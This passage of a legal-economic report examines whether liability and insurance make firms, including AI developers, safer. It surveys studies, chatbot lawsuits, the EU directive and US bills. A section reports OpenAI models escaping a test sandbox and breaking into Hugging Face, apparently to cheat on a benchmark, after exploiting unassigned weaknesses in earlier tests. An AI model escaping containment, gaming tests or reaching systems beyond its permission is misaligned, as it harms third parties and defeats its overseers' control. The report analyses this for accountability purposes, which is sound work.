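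The environmental results were larger. Before the rule, firms that left the industry abandoned about 8 unplugged wells for every 100 leases they had operated; afterwards, they abandoned about 2.5. The total number of abandoned wells fell from roughly 16 a month to 3. The rate of rule violations fell by about 23%. Small producers committed noticeably fewer violations of water-protection rules, while large producers hardly changed. The judgment-proof model predicts this difference if large producers could already pay for the damage they did.

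The evidence on abandoned wells is weaker than the evidence on exits because it compares the whole state before and after the rule. Oil prices rose in the following years, which gave firms a reason to keep wells instead of abandoning them. The drop was about as large when Boomhower compared only the year before the change with the year after, but that estimate uses far fewer firms and is much less precise.

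Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The production that disappeared was expensive to extract, and Boomhower thinks it may have cost society more than it was worth. This fits Shavell's prediction that judgment-proof firms do too much of a dangerous activity.

### Leaving the risk with someone who cannot pay

Texas stopped firms from avoiding liability in one way, but they have others. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) examined work that makes people ill many years later. A manufacturer that uses a carcinogenic solvent can hand that part of the process to a small separate company. By the time workers develop cancer, the small company may have closed or may own almost nothing, and the manufacturer's assets are safe.

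Ringleb and Wiggins linked a change in American liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries, and suggested that this kind of divestiture may be a significant problem. But counting new companies is an indirect way to detect divestiture, because higher liability costs can also change competition in an industry so that new firms enter for ordinary commercial reasons, even if they could all pay their victims.

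In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Austin and Alberini (2001) compared accidental releases of pollution across American states that had introduced strict liability for contaminated sites at different times. They suggest that small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, but that the number of these firms did not necessarily grow.

They also found that strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but only in a statistical model that accounted for why states adopted it. A state with many spills may be more likely to pass a strict law and could still have more spills than lenient states afterward, so a simple comparison could make the law look useless or even harmful. Correcting for this is sensible, but the result then depends on how well the model explains why states passed these laws.

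The US Supreme Court's ruling in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) allowed a cleaner test of whether liability makes firms safer. The federal Superfund law makes companies pay to clean up land they have contaminated, and the ruling made it harder to hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's cleanup costs. Appeals courts in some parts of the country had already protected parents this strongly, so the ruling changed little there. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) used those areas as the comparison group and found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% where the ruling gave parents new protection.

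The subsidiaries were investing less in pollution control, not producing more. In their slides, Akey and Appel attribute the rise to the subsidiaries that were least able to pay. Sussman (2019), in *Discussion*, notes that the increase was in emissions to the ground and that measures to reduce pollution from production fell by 15–17%. Superfund mainly covers contaminated land, so the increase was in the kind of pollution that the ruling had made cheaper for the parent.

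A change of 5–9% is modest, but the ruling removed only part of the threat of liability, because the subsidiaries were still liable. The main limitation in applying this result to catastrophes is that toxic emissions include routine releases that a plant's managers know about and can plan for. A company might respond to the cost of those releases and still ignore an accident it thinks will never happen.

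Firms can also sell the hazard. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed American oil and gas wells as they changed hands. Wells that earn little are the most likely to be sold, especially to firms with little revenue. After a sale, wells produce about as much as similar unsold wells, but the new owners are less likely to plug them.

A new owner might leave a well unplugged in the hope of restarting it. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports plugging five years after a sale among wells that no longer produced, which makes that explanation less likely but still possible. In an interview for Resources for the Future, *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans*, Armitage favoured requiring adequate bonds from the start of a well's life. The bond would then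 have to be in place while the well still earns enough to pay for it.

### The dispute over product liability

Although Shavell's models supply much of the theoretical case for liability, he and Polinsky argue in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) that makers of many products would be about as careful without the threat of lawsuits. A company whose heaters catch fire will lose customers, and most products also have to meet safety regulations. If those two pressures already lead companies to take the right precautions, liability does little more to improve safety.

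Polinsky and Shavell cite studies of several widely sold products to argue that product liability has only a small benefit, which they weigh against the high legal cost of compensating victims through the courts. They conclude that product liability is often unwarranted where markets and regulation are strong, but may be desirable where these are weak.

The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* also warns that liability could keep dangerous old products on the market. Courts find it harder to judge innovative products than familiar ones, and may be biased against unfamiliar risks. A new product that is safer overall could therefore face more lawsuits than the one it replaces because it fails in a different way. This argument is plausible for something like a new kind of brake, but it assumes that the new product is safer, which is uncertain when a technology might cause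 a disaster.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in the same journal that product liability is not merely an inferior form of regulation or insurance, because it also gives an injured person a right to hold the responsible company to account. In their view, a calculation of accidents prevented per dollar leaves out that right. They also think the evidence is too thin to support such a sweeping conclusion about safety.

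Polinsky and Shavell's critics have a point about the evidence. A study that finds no effect may have looked at a product whose makers already faced strong pressure from customers and regulators, and a few products can't represent all products. But having the right to hold a company to account doesn't mean that companies behave more safely because of it, and Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning about safety seems sound for ordinary consumer goods.

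The argument that market pressure makes firms safer does not extend to harm to strangers, because customers have little reason to avoid a cheap solvent that poisons somebody else's well. If regulation is also undeveloped, as it tends to be for new technology, neither market pressure nor regulation makes liability redundant, so liability can still be justified under Polinsky and Shavell's criterion.

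The best-known measurement in this debate concerns a product's users. In 1994 Congress protected makers of small aircraft from product liability claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue the maker. Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, apparently in part because they flew modestly less.

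Less liability probably meant more safety for these aircraft. But the makers had built them decades earlier and could not redesign them, so only the owners and pilots could respond. The study is therefore convincing evidence of how users respond, but it would not detect whether the 1994 law also made the design of new aircraft slightly less safe. The gain also depends on potential victims being able to protect themselves, as pilots can by staying on the ground in bad weather. People who live near a reactor can do almost nothing to prevent a meltdown.

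### Experiments with injurers who can go bankrupt

In laboratory experiments, the experimenter decides who faces which liability rule, so there is no need to find similar states or firms to compare. *Relative performance of liability rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2014) compared no liability, strict liability and negligence by having participants play firms whose accidents would harm third parties. Each firm could spend money to make an accident less likely, but the authorities could not see how much it spent, and it could not always afford to compensate the victims.

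In an earlier version of the paper, Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012) report that both liability rules led to more spending on safety than no liability did, and that they worked equally well. The amount a firm could pay made no difference to its spending. Angelova and colleagues list this among the results their theory predicted for this game, so it does not contradict the judgment-proof model, in which poorer injurers take less care.

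Unexpectedly, participants without any liability spent much more on safety than a purely selfish player would have, and liability made much less difference than predicted. People seem to dislike hurting others even when they don't have to pay for the harm, so liability changes their behavior less.

In another experiment, *Laws and Norms*, people could choose actions that benefited themselves but might impose losses on strangers. In one version, the experimenters enforced liability so weakly that it gave a selfish person no reason to behave differently. Liability rules still made people more considerate of others, and strict liability seemed to do so more than negligence. Perhaps people take a rule that makes them pay for harm as a sign that causing it is wrong.

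If that is right, liability could have some effect even on a firm that could never pay for its worst accident. I would not rely on it much for large companies, though a reader might reasonably rely on it more.

Participants in a laboratory decide alone, with small sums at stake and no competitors, whereas a manager who skips a precaution shares the decision with colleagues, answers to shareholders and may never meet anyone who could be hurt.

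### From leaks to catastrophes

These studies provide much stronger evidence for some of the five conditions under which liability and insurance prevent accidents than for others. The Texas bonds and the *Bestfoods* ruling are good evidence that it matters whether somebody can pay for the harm. The experience with Michigan's fuel tanks is good evidence that premiums reduce accidents when they reflect the risk. *Bestfoods* and the state laws on contaminated sites also suggest that firms notice whether a court will hold them liable.

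None of the studies tests whether damages match the harm. Evidence that decision-makers respond to the price comes mostly from small businesses, where the person who pays the premium often also decides when to replace the tank. Large Texas producers hardly reacted to the bond requirement. They may have had no need to, so their behavior doesn't show how the managers of a very large company would respond to a premium.

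The losses were also small enough for insurance to work. Michigan's tank owners had $1 million of cover, eight times the $125,000 average cost of cleaning up a leak. A nuclear disaster on the scale of Chernobyl would cost many times more than the available cover. Insurers could also learn from thousands of past leaks that old steel tanks were dangerous, and they could check a tank's age and material from its paperwork.

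Pollution insurers had chosen to work where those advantages existed. Katzman reports that only about eight were left worldwide by the end of 1984, after London reinsurers withdrew. Most covered small sites such as petrol stations and dry cleaners, and only two covered heavy risks such as chemical plants. Good results from fuel tanks therefore come from the part of the market insurers found easiest, and may overstate what insurers could do for a chemical plant.

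Much of the improvement in Michigan and Texas came from the worst sites closing or the worst firms leaving. An industry with thousands of small operators can lose some of them without much disruption. If only a handful of companies run a technology, refusing to insure one is a far bigger decision, and the insurer would probably face heavy pressure to reverse it.

A study of this kind can't distinguish an effect from chance without many accidents, so it is unlikely to include a catastrophe. Suppose insurance reduces accidents by 23%, as in Michigan, and a researcher compares 100 insured firms with 100 uninsured ones. The uninsured group would need to have about 134 accidents, against 103 in the insured group, before the difference reached two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance. Michigan's petrol stations had more leaks than that every year. But if each uninsured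 firm had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year, the group would have one every ten years on average, and reaching 134 would take more than 1,300 years.

Researchers can count minor incidents instead, but these may have different causes from disasters. Chernobyl's reactor could have run for years with few leaks despite the flaw in its emergency shutdown, and an insurer that based premiums on that record would have charged its owner less.

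## What courts and statutes hold AI developers liable for

Insurers have a reason to charge careless AI developers more only if courts would make those developers pay for accidents. As of December 2026, it is hard to predict when an American court would do so. Families have sued over suicides, psychotic episodes and a mass shooting that they blame on chatbots, but no such case seems to have reached a verdict. A new European Union law clearly covers software but excludes many of the losses a catastrophe would cause.

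### Is a chatbot a product?

Product liability applies to products, not services, so developers have a reason to call their chatbots services. OpenAI described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the courts agree, victims will generally have to prove that the company was careless.

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, after her teenage son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss her claims. Moody's explains in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026* that the court looked at the defects she alleged, which were design features such as the lack of an age check rather than the ideas the chatbot expressed.

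Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. National Law Review describes it as a decision that the chatbot was a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the question as open. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but at a stage when courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true. The case then settled before a jury heard the evidence or a higher court reviewed her reasoning.

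Plaintiffs have also used the distinction between design and content against social media companies. Section 230 of a 1996 law protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. But in March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman through features such as infinite scroll, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*. The judge upheld the verdict in June, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of its content, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Section 230 should help AI companies less, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model. Courts had already rejected the Section 230 defence for chatbots by June, according to Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that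 could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*.

Twelve cases against OpenAI have been proceeding together in San Francisco since February 2026, and lawyers keep filing more. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three suits, including one about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after ChatGPT allegedly persuaded him that death was freedom. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children at risk. Claims about misleading marketing may succeed even if ChatGPT is a service rather than a product.

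### What counts as a defect in a model

Most AI product cases will probably depend on whether the model's design was defective. Every user of a model version gets the same trained parameters, so a harmful answer is rarely a manufacturing defect, the only kind of defect for which liability is fully strict. An on-screen warning may help the user, but it does not protect third parties, such as patients in a hospital that the model attacks.

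In many states, a plaintiff who claims that a product's design was defective has to show that there was a reasonable alternative. That is fairly easy for a chatbot app, which could have checked users' ages or ended conversations about suicide. It is harder if the defect is in the model itself, because developers do not write a model's behaviour line by line. The plaintiff would have to show that different training or an added filter would have prevented the harm without making the model much less useful. The best evidence might be a competitor's model that refused the same request.

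California law makes it easier for victims to win. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can show that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. OpenAI would presumably want a jury to consider the benefits of ChatGPT as a whole, which any one victim's injury would struggle to outweigh. The plaintiffs would rather compare the model with and without one missing safeguard. Economic theory supports the plaintiffs' approach, because Hand's formula compares the cost of each precaution with the expected harm that precaution would prevent.

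The plaintiffs in San Francisco blame ChatGPT's "sycophantic design". They say OpenAI trained it to please its users even when they were delusional. The claim concerns the model's training as well as the app around it, so a ruling on it could matter for other kinds of harm. But some states limit product liability to physical injuries. A federal court in New York dismissed *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a gambling-addiction case, for that reason in December 2025, according to Mondaq.

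### When negligence is enough

Someone who suffers a physical injury can sue for negligence whether or not the AI model counts as a product. Weil thinks these suits will rarely succeed against a developer that follows standard practice. If a company runs the usual safety tests and somebody then tricks its model into operating a huge scam, he expects the company to escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards would probably fail.

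He is probably right that courts will not question the decision to build the model. He points out that if he ran someone over in his SUV, the court would ask whether he was speeding or texting, not whether he needed such a large car. But he may be too pessimistic about a company that keeps offering a model after learning that its safeguards have failed, since a court can easily ask why it did not suspend access.

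Weil wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like keeping a tiger, so that developers are strictly liable. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he adds that courts would find this rule easier to apply than negligence. No court is known to have treated AI development this way.

### The European directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states had until that date to write it into national law, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive treats all software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet, so the American argument that software is a service rather than a product largely doesn't apply in the EU.

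Victims do not have to prove carelessness, only that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive helps them with the proof in two ways:

- **Disclosure.** If a victim presents a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
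- **Presumptions.** If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, the victim need only show that it is likely. The court then presumes it, and the developer has to disprove it.

The directive also drops an old option for member states to cap liability for identical products at €70 million. Developers can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Some member states may exclude this defence. It should not help a developer that knew its model could be tricked but did not know how to fix the problem.

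Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged private property and lost private data. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination, or property that the owner uses only for work. If an attack by an AI system shut down a European hospital and closed a factory for a month, the relatives of a patient who died as a result could claim, but the company that owns the factory could not.

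A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered some of the gap. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence-type claims under national law easier to win, partly by presuming that a developer's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The factory therefore has to rely on national law, which varies by country. For example, French courts compensate purely financial losses more readily than German courts do.

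### Obstacles to a catastrophic claim

Suppose criminals use an American company's model to write software that disables hospitals and banks in several countries. Two hundred patients die, and businesses lose $50 billion in income. At $5 million per death, the total harm is $51 billion.

The developer's first defence would be that the criminals are to blame. OpenAI is making this argument in three lawsuits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field (2026), *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court on 25 November to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). American courts sometimes hold a company liable for someone else's crime,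 but usually only if the crime was a foreseeable result of the company's carelessness. The EU directive is stricter, because a developer whose defective product contributed to the harm owes the victim full compensation even if a third party also caused it.

Whether a crime was foreseeable depends on how specifically the court describes it. OpenAI says it could not have known what the Florida gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer facing the hospital claims could likewise say that it had never heard of these criminals. But if the court asks only whether somebody would use a capable model for hacking, the developer's own safety tests may show that it expected this. A company that fears lawsuits may therefore prefer to test less, unless courts treat a failure to test as negligent in itself.

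Even a proven mistake may not have caused the attack. Suppose the developer left out a filter that stops 40% of such attempts. If the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000, the filter would reduce expected losses by 0.4 × 0.001 × $51 billion, or about $20 million a year. A developer that could have installed it for $1 million was clearly negligent. But the filter probably would not have stopped this attack, since it fails 60% of the time. Under the usual more-likely-than-not test, the developer would owe nothing, just as a reactor operator would owe nothing for most radiation cancers. Victims would have a stronger case if they could show that the filter would have blocked the criminals' requests, but the developer probably holds that evidence.

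A successful claim would still cover only a small part of the harm, because American courts rarely award damages in negligence for purely financial losses. In 2019 California's Supreme Court denied damages to businesses that lost income after a large gas leak near Los Angeles, because the leak had not injured anyone in those businesses or damaged their property. Under that rule the developer would owe $1 billion for the deaths and nothing for most of the other $50 billion, so it would pay for about 2% of the harm even if it could afford to pay for all of it.

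Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are harder to control because the developer cannot withdraw them or see how people use them. Weil thinks a court could plausibly hold Meta liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with a modified version of its Llama model, but not if Chinese companies learned from Llama, caught up, and frightened OpenAI into releasing something unsafe. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects hobbyists, but not necessarily a large company that releases a model to win customers.

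Victims abroad can try to sue in the developer's home state. A Canadian mother has sued OpenAI in California over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). So have the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). But American courts can refuse cases they think belong elsewhere. In 1986 a New York judge sent the claims over the Bhopal gas disaster, which killed thousands, to India, where the American parent company settled for $470 million. If victims win at home, the developer may own nothing there. The EU directive reduces this problem by also making importers liable, but people who download a model from a foreign website may have no importer to sue.

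### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their safeguards relaxed. The models escaped the isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face believes the models were trying to cheat on the test by stealing its solutions, according to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The models reached a limited set of internal datasets and some service credentials (HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox who reports and who answers* (2026)), and entered four accounts at four other services (Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*).

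If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the hack, it would avoid several of the usual obstacles. No criminal misused the models, and OpenAI has identified itself, has money and has admitted relaxing the safeguards. Weil still thinks, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, that Hugging Face might lose a negligence case. It would have to show that OpenAI's precautions were unreasonable given what the company knew, which could be hard because testing a model without its usual safeguards has real benefits.

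There is some evidence that OpenAI should have expected trouble. In May, researchers from OpenAI and other institutions had published a paper on ExploitGym, the benchmark used in the test. According to the blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags (proofs of a successful attack) in that study, but 90 did not count because the model had exploited a different weakness from the assigned one. Attacking the wrong flaw inside a test is much less serious than attacking another company, but it suggests that the models would not stay within their instructions, which is a good reason to make the test environment very secure.

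Hugging Face's losses may also fall outside negligence law, because they seem to be mainly investigation and repair costs. Federal and Californian hacking laws let victims recover such costs, but they were written for deliberate hackers. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who "intentionally" enter a computer without permission. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask whether it could reach a company whose AI agent acted without direct human instruction. Weil doubts that it could. Hugging Face may therefore be unable to recover its losses under either negligence or hacking law.

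| Who could sue OpenAI | For what | Under which rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Investigation and repairs | Negligence | Proving carelessness; purely financial loss |
| Hugging Face | The same costs | Federal or Californian hacking law | Showing that OpenAI itself acted intentionally or knowingly |
| Owners of the accounts at other services | Clean-up and misuse of their accounts | The same rules | The same, with smaller losses |
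| Hugging Face's customers | Exposed data, if there was any | Negligence or privacy law | Showing a loss |
| Any of these | Any of these losses | Product liability | OpenAI was using the models itself, not selling them |

The last row is important for catastrophic risk because an AI system could do great damage before its developer sells it. The EU directive would not help Hugging Face either, because it excludes products that never reached the market and gives companies no right to compensation.

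Employers are liable for wrongs their staff commit in the course of their work. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the same exercise, OpenAI would be liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. Weil compares this with a nightclub that must pay when its bouncer is too rough at the door, but not when he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The models resemble the rough bouncer because they were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set. If courts extended the employer rule to AI, OpenAI would probably have to pay. But a developer might escape liability for a model that pursued goals of its own, which is the case that worries many safety researchers most.

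Hugging Face's chief executive has said he does not plan to sue (Independent Tribune, *When AI goes rogue*), but Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face. LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's hacking law. It also relies on a California statute, in force since January, that bars developers and users of AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). LASST wants the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

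The California statute removes one defense but does not make developers strictly liable. LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, which is presumably why it alleges that the company knew its agents were running without proper safeguards (Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). LASST may also struggle to show that it is entitled to sue, because the hacking law gives damages to owners of computers or data who suffer a loss.

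Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events during the intrusion but could not tell whose model was responsible until OpenAI came forward five days later (Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap*). Without that admission, Hugging Face would not have known whom to sue. In a similar incident, Meta blamed a contractor, Irregular, for accidentally giving a Meta model internet access during a test. If a court agreed and held only Irregular liable, it might have far less money than Meta to compensate victims.

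### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023) that developers should usually pay for harm even when somebody else misuses their product.

1. If enough people use a product, some will misuse it, however often the maker tells them not to. Pilots of one aircraft kept retracting the wheels on landing because that lever looked just like the one for the wing flaps. The solution was to put a small rubber wheel on the lever.
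2. Liability is not a ban. A railway that has to pay for the crop fires its sparks cause will keep running if its trains are worth more than the crops.
3. In a world where bargaining cost nothing, it would not matter who was liable, because the railway could pay farmers to plant clover, which burns less easily. Real bargaining is expensive, so the law should generally make whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply pay for it.

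Wentworth concludes that makers should usually be liable for misuse, because only they can reduce it across millions of users. He cites the American laws that made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Employers then installed guards on machines, and accident rates fell. The example is useful, but factories were changing in many other ways at the time, and injured workers were rarely trying to cause harm.

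Commenters on the essay objected that malice is different from carelessness. A designer can prevent a careless mistake for all users with one fix, but a criminal will look for a way around each safeguard, and the damage has no obvious limit. Victims may also be able to take cheaper precautions, since locking up an heirloom costs less than designing a backpack that cannot carry stolen goods. Owners may stop locking things up if only the maker pays for the theft.

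These objections are weaker for a model that runs on the developer's own computers than for a backpack, because the developer can see suspicious requests, block the user and improve its filters the same day. They are much stronger for an open-weight model, because the developer usually has no easy way to prevent misuse after releasing it. Hospitals can also protect themselves by updating their software, so it is reasonable to expect some care from them, but they can hardly prepare for every new kind of attack.

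Wentworth proposes that when someone maliciously uses a product to commit a crime, its maker could recover the damages from the criminal, and so would bear the loss only if the criminal could not pay. One commenter asked whether this rule would have bankrupted Boeing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Another took a figure of $150,000 per death from life insurance, which would make Boeing liable for about $450 million for roughly 3,000 deaths. A third derived $25 million per death from a talcum powder case, which would raise the total to $75 billion, half of Boeing's value at the time of the discussion. Whether liability adds to a maker's costs or effectively bans its product therefore depends heavily on how courts value a life.

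### Is a model only a component?

Developers can also argue that a general-purpose model is a component. A company that builds a medical adviser on someone else's model chooses its users, instructions and warnings. American law generally makes a component supplier liable only if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in designing the finished product in a way that made it unsafe. The EU directive also makes manufacturers of defective components liable, but exempts them if the defect came from the design of the finished product.

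The objection is reasonable when a model works as described and another company uses it for something unsuitable, but less convincing when a customer asks for help with accounts and the model attacks a bank. The customer cannot retrain the model, and the same flaw may be present in thousands of other products. Courts would still have to decide what makes a general-purpose component safe when nobody has specified its purpose. The objection does not apply to ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a finished product, or to the Hugging Face break-in, where no other company had built anything on the models.

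### Bills that would change the rules

None of the federal liability bills seems to have become law by early December 2026. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue developers for unsafe design or inadequate warnings. *New legislation would apply product liability principles to AI* (McCarty, 2026) notes that software sold as a service has usually been less exposed to liability than products.

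A draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March would cover financial and reputational harm as well as injuries, which would remove one of the largest obstacles to a claim for catastrophic harm. Victims of a "manifestly unreasonable" design would not have to propose a better one, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

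After the Hugging Face break-in, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards despite having reason to know that an agent could hack (MeriTalk, *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*). The bill would remove the need to prove intent, but someone would still have to prove what safeguards are reasonable. Law professor Paul Ohm advised a Senate subcommittee that strict liability should apply to deaths and serious injuries from AI cyberattacks (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

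Hawley argues that companies will take more care over safety if they have to pay for what their agents do (MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). Opponents reply that liability would slow American companies in competing with China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares Hawley's plan to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to escape. That comparison fits cases where a human criminal misuses a chatbot, but at Hugging Face the AI caused the harm on its own.

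The worry about competition is more serious. Weil answers that strict liability discourages a project only when its expected harm exceeds its benefits, and that the government can directly subsidise AI that has wide public benefits. His argument is right in theory if courts set damages accurately. Foreign developers would also face liability for harm in the United States, but Weil concedes that courts may be unable to enforce a judgment against a company with no American assets.

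Other bills would protect developers, such as Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act from June 2025. It would shield them from some lawsuits when doctors, lawyers and other professionals use their systems, provided they publish how the systems work and where they fail. Such protection may be sensible for ordinary mistakes, because professionals can check many answers before acting on them, but it would be a poor model for disasters that no user can foresee.

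Federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, could protect developers more broadly, because most liability law comes from the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order is not a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would combine a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The effect on liability would depend on the wording. An override of "AI laws" would probably leave ordinary negligence law in place, but it might remove California's ban on defendants blaming the AI.

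The FRONTIER Act, a House bill about the largest AI models, would limit what states can require on risk reports, audits and incident reporting. It expressly preserves generally applicable law, which should include most claims for damages (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)). Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed in November also preserving stricter state rules. The industry's main argument for pre-emption is that conflicting state requirements are expensive, especially for small companies. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia replied that even a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

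Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But most bills need 60 Senate votes, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI rules, so the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco may resolve more liability questions than Congress does in the next two years.

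## What insurers will cover, and whether they make the insured safer

Insurers would pay for only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe, even if a court held an AI developer liable for all of them. No company seems to hold more than about $20 billion of cover, and AI developers hold far less. Insurers might still make developers safer by choosing whom to cover and on what terms, which is the main reason some lawyers and economists want to involve them.

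### How much insurers can pay

American property and casualty insurers, which cover buildings, cars and liability, own about $1.1 trillion more than they expect to owe, according to Trout. This surplus is enough to pay for two $500 billion accidents, but it also backs every policy they have sold. Trout estimates from their premiums that these policies provide $30–45 trillion of coverage, or roughly $27 to $41 for each dollar of surplus. Insurers can sell that much coverage because their customers don't all have major losses in the same year. They could not commit half of their surplus to covering one AI developer without giving up much of their other business.

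How much insurers will cover depends on how much they are willing to risk as well as how much they own. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are for a few billion dollars. Some companies hold several large policies, but Trout thinks none has more than $20 billion of cover in total. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion, equal to about 3% of American insurers' surplus today. Many insurers then stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it.

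Trout tested whether frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay a $20 billion judgment. Based on mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each have paid it easily. Small developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic would have had to raise the money from investors, who might have pulled out instead.

Anthropic could now pay $20 billion in cash. It has $131 billion on hand, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company applied to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 (IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*), and its filing shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*). Most of that loss came from revaluing notes that will turn into shares, according to thezvi.

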